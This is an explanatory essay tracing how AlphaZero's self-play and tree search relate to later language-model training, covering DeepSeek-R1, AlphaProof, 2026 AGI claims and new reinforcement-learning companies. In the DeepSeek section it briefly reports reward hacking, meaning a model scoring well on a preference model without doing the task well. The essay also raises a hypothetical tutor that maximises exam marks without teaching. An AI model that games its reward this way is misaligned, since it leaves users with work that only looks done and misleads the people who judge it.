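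In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months earlier, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, at an event in China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's Chinese business, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science. The comparison caught on, but it is one well-placed observer's interpretation. The State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo had played a professional. AlphaGo may have made the 2017 plan more ambitious or easier to win support for, but nobody can say by how much.

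AlphaZero itself had even less visible influence. Kissinger ended his essay by suggesting a presidential commission on AI, but a member of Congress had already introduced a bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in March 2018, before the essay appeared. Congress created that commission in August.

Researchers can also turn to games because they need support. In the 1970s a critical British review, the Lighthill report, led governments to cut AI funding. Ensmenger notes that chess tournaments were especially valuable then because they let researchers show the public steady progress, which other branches of AI could not easily do. This was one reason chess looked more central to AI than it was.

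### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research organisation, examined both statements and found that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it or a standard of evidence.

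These claims resemble the headlines of 2017 in one respect. Both men had a commercial interest in what they said, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. Bryson's warning about publicity applies to them at least as well as to DeepMind. Musser writes that in the years of chess and Go, the field responded to each advance by redrawing the line between people and machines to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

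But with AlphaZero, people had to infer that a system extremely good at one thing would soon be good at others, while Astra has already been tested on many of the others. Its scores, as listed by the AGI Society, cover mathematics, computer use, programming, cybersecurity and professional work. They range from about 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench, with 72.6% on a test of computer use. The first-step fallacy is much less of a danger here, because nobody has to guess from a single game how broad Astra's abilities are.

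Readers took AlphaZero for one program that had mastered three games, when it was three separately trained players. The same kind of mistake is still easy to make. The AGI Society warns that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several AI systems can do between them. For example, a different OpenAI model produced the proof on the Navier–Stokes problem that people cited in support of the AGI claims.

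The remaining disagreement is over how much breadth is enough. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen, and said that a system would need to complete at least eight. Marcus and Brundage set this standard before seeing the result, which is an advantage, but it is only one proposal among many. The AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test.

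## What general-purpose models took from AlphaZero

The models behind the AGI claims of 2026 are large language models, which begin by learning to predict human text, whereas AlphaZero used no human games. But the later training of language models resembles AlphaZero's. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Some of the people behind AlphaZero see this as the return of their method.

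### The case for descent

Ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis predicted in *From games to biology and beyond* (March 2026) that AlphaGo's search and planning techniques would be "critical for AGI" when combined with specialised tools and the world models in Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. A world model is a learned ability to predict how the world behaves. Hassabis also wrote that the latest Gemini models already use "some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero" to reason, but he did not say which ones.

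His list of AlphaGo's successors is generous. It includes AlphaFold, which used neither self-play nor tree search, and AlphaEvolve, which he says explores computer code as AlphaGo searched for moves. Almost any program that tries possibilities and keeps the good ones "searches" in this sense, including many older than AlphaGo.

Silver and Sutton (2025) gave a fuller argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They think that learning from people limits what AI systems can achieve, because human data cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago might reason about physics as Newton did, but would need experiments to get further. They expect future AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They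 cite AlphaZero as evidence that such learning keeps improving with more computing power.

### Breadth from human text

Silver and Sutton also provide much of the case that general-purpose models did not descend from AlphaZero. They concede that reinforcement learning in games never "leapt the gap" from closed problems with exact scores to open-ended ones. Language models could handle open-ended problems because they learned from human text, which contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. As a result, they write, researchers largely discarded the older approach.

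The order of events supports this account. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of written tasks with no reinforcement learning. Companies then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score. Training on problems with checkable answers became prominent only with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, when language models could already attempt many kinds of tasks.

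Language models resemble AlphaGo, which began by imitating human players, more than they resemble AlphaZero. Nobody has built a leading general-purpose model without first training it to imitate human writing.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute by checking an answer. The program might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics question with the known solution, or run the model's code on a set of tests. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

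To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a large language model that had already learned from human text. It skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but "zero" here means no human examples of how to reason through the training questions, which is a much weaker condition than no human data.

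For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program gives every answer a score *r*, which combines a reward for being correct and a reward for following the required format, with equal weight. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the word choices in that answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. A penalty also keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek replaced this reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepNash, the Stratego program, used a similar penalty and also updated its reference.

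Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, so their scores differ only by correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its *A* is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

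Reinforcement learning can't train a language model from random parameters. A game between two random chess players still has a result, but a random language model produces gibberish. DeepSeek tracked progress on the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even a model that could write random numbers in the right format, given 16 tries at each problem, would find the answer to only about one problem in 60, and its reasoning would be worthless. DeepSeek's model already solved 15.6% of the problems before reinforcement learning began.

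By the end it solved 77.9%. It had also learned, without being shown how, to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, but it had to learn everything from them.

DeepSeek's failures show how much the starting model matters. The same training did not meaningfully improve two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a sufficiently large model. However, the method did work on Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the ordinary way. Relevant knowledge may therefore matter as much as size.

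### The two loops compared

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random parameters | a model trained on human text |
| Source of problems | positions from its own games | a fixed collection of questions |
| Source of the score | the rules of the game | a known answer or a set of tests |
| Source of improvement | a tree search finds better moves than the network alone | some of the 16 answers are better than others |
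| What the network learns | the search's preferences and the result of the game | to make the better answers more likely |
| Search when in use | yes | no, only one long written answer |

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both learn from their own attempts, using an exact score. TD-Gammon had already learned backgammon this way in 1992. R1-Zero has no opponent, value network or tree search, so it lacks most of what distinguishes AlphaZero from earlier programs. AlphaZero's search gives its network a specific target for every move, while R1-Zero gets one score for a whole answer, which may be thousands of words long. Training applies that score to every word, including any useless steps on the way to a correct result.

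R1-Zero can search to some extent within its long answers by trying an approach, rejecting it and starting again. But it learned to do this in ordinary text, without a separate program to keep track of the alternatives.

Training on exact scores also produced a narrower model. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built the finished model, R1, in several stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how these stages alternate between reinforcement learning and imitating selected examples, about 800,000 of them in one stage. On a test of following precise instructions, R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

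Writing can't be checked against a correct answer, so DeepSeek scored responses to general requests with models that predict which answer people would prefer. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer encouraged reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task well. AlphaZero could not reward hack, because winning under the rules was both its score and its task.

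### DeepSeek tries tree search

DeepSeek tried to use more of AlphaZero's method. Its researchers write that AlphaGo and AlphaZero inspired them to test Monte Carlo tree search. They had the model divide its answers into reasoning steps, which served as moves, and a value model estimated how promising each partial answer was. They planned to train both models on the answers the search found and then repeat the process, as AlphaZero did.

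The first problem was that the search had too many possibilities to cover. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. The finished R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of contest questions. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

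The other problem was the value model. AlphaZero's value network learned from the definite results of its games, but it is much harder to judge whether half a page of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Without reliable values, the search could not produce better examples for the next round of training.

DeepSeek found that tree search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but could not get the cycle of repeated improvement to work. The company cautions that its failure doesn't rule the approach out, and *DeepSearch* (2025) later proposed tree search to get around a bottleneck in training with verifiable rewards. Still, DeepSeek's experience shows that a strong reasoning model can do without the search that was central to AlphaZero.

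### Models that set their own problems

AlphaZero's practice got harder as it improved because it played against itself. A language model trained on a fixed list of questions eventually solves the ones it can and then learns nothing more from them. In 2025, several groups tried to address this by having language models write their own questions.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve short programming puzzles, for example predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. A computer ran the program to check each answer. The model earned nothing for setting a puzzle that it always or never solved. Otherwise, it earned one minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. This scoring pushed the model to set puzzles that were hard but possible.

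The resulting models trained without human-written questions, and on average they did better at programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of such questions. But they too had started as ordinary language models, and a computer had to be able to check the puzzles by running code.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to train a model without an external check on its answers. One model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The solver improved at first, but as the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A model trained on its own most common answers can reinforce its mistakes. In AlphaZero's training, by contrast, the rules of the game determined the winner, however badly both sides played.

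Reliable scores are harder to get for everyday work. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) contrasts AlphaGo, which had clear rewards, with language agents that use tools and websites to carry out tasks. Most of these agents still learn by imitating experts because they lack reliable scores. The paper suggests that they could at least learn from the results of their own actions, even without a score. *Echo* (2026) likewise points out that no program can judge whether an action in open-ended work achieved what the user wanted, and proposes learning from the changes that users make to an agent's work.

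### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, is the clearest link between AlphaZero and language models. Hassabis calls it the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the program. Silver and several others who had worked on AlphaZero co-wrote the paper.

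AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Someone using Lean starts with a statement to prove and enters commands called tactics. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic can split the goal into proving Q and proving P, which both follow directly from the assumption. Lean rejects invalid tactics and, after each valid one, works out what remains to be proved.

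Lean serves as an exact simulator for AlphaProof, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Theorem proving has no opponent, so AlphaProof can explore a single tree until it finds a proof, without committing to a move and waiting for a reply.

The network has 3 billion parameters and, like AlphaZero's, two outputs. The policy output proposes tactics, and the value output estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero's. There are infinitely many possible tactics, so the search tries only a sample from the policy and draws more samples at promising points.

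When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. The search concentrates on whichever looks hardest, since proving the others is useless if that one fails. AlphaProof loses one point per step, but only the longest branch of a split goal counts. Two branches of five steps therefore lose fewer points than one of three and one of seven, although both proofs have ten steps. This scoring favors dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

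So far this is very close to AlphaZero, but AlphaProof learned from human work first. DeepMind trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of steps from human-written Lean proofs. Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of the training data came from those proofs.

It also needed problems, because mathematics has no equivalent of the starting position in chess, from which self-play can reach every kind of position. Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems written in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini translate them into Lean. The model produced several versions of each, about 80 million in total. The translations were often wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, the model translated 60% correctly at the first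 attempt.

A mistranslated problem is still useful because it is a precise statement, and AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each one. The training system prioritized new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. The network then learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. Translating the human-written problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for reinforcement learning, the part of AlphaProof's training that most resembled AlphaZero's.

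For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and a copy of AlphaProof practises on them before trying the original again. Lean checks every proof, so this method avoids the false answers that undermined R-Zero. The table gives the share of problems solved in two sets that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

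| Average computing per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practising on variants clearly helped, but even the smaller of the two training budgets is 100 times the larger search budget, so some of the gain might have come from searching for longer.

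At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, far longer than contestants have.

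Three problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and on these the language model and the search worked together. Gemini proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem, 98% for another, but only 7% for the third. It then proved the correct answer to each. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, was also its weakest subject on past exam papers.

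DeepSeek had difficulty with tree search partly because it lacked advantages that AlphaProof has. AlphaProof searches over complete proof steps rather than fragments of words, Lean immediately rejects invalid steps, and the value network has a well-defined quantity to predict. Tree search transferred from chess to mathematics once the mathematics was in a form that shared these features with chess.

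But AlphaProof is specialized and can't hold a conversation or write an essay. Gemini, a general-purpose model, surpassed AlphaProof's IMO result within a year. In 2025, its Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Hassabis describes Deep Think's approach as "inspired by AlphaGo". DeepMind says Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them, which is a kind of search. It has not published enough to show how closely this search resembles AlphaZero's.

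### The mathematics of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had moved from contest problems to major open questions. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page proof that OpenAI released on 24 November. The proof belongs to the same collection of machine-generated mathematics as results the company released in October.

The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size takes 8 times as much work. Mathematicians had long conjectured that the best possible exponent was 2, but OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8.

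AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices could not have proved this result. Finding an algorithm shows that a certain speed is possible, but the new proof also had to show that no algorithm can be faster.

Lean was used here too, to check the finished proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the group independently rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and confirmed it with two different checking programs. The audit doesn't show whether the model had trained with Lean, as AlphaProof did, or used any kind of tree search.

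Outsiders know little about the model behind the proof, which *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes only as an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI may have trained it with verifiable rewards, since they suit mathematics so well. That would make it similar to R1-Zero, but it would not be evidence that OpenAI had used the parts of AlphaZero that DeepSeek tried and dropped.

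Faisal also reports that the proof contained a second important result, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. While deriving the exponent, the model had proved a new lower limit on the size of the circuits needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside mathematicians pointed out that this answered a question open since the 1970s.

The episode illustrates a limit that Hubert and colleagues had identified in AlphaProof. A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct but not that it is interesting, and they regard teaching AI mathematical taste as an open problem. Hassabis sets a similar test for creativity. In Fast Company's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), he says AI should be able to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and that today's systems are "nowhere near that". Nobody has written an exact score for beauty like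 the one a program gets for a win or a valid proof.

### Silver's and Sutton's companies

Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the stronger version of his argument. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM" and says it will use Google's cloud computers to build "superlearners".

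The investment shows that some wealthy people find Silver's argument plausible, but it does not settle where the scores will come from. Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of measurable results. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a language tutor from exam marks. The user's satisfaction would help determine which measurements count, and by how much.

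This would give the program a score, but a less trustworthy one than a win at chess. A language tutor that maximises exam marks might teach its pupils to pass exams but not to speak the language. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such errors over time, but they acknowledge that it can't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. They also acknowledge that real experience is slow to gather. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials.

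Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning while it is in use.
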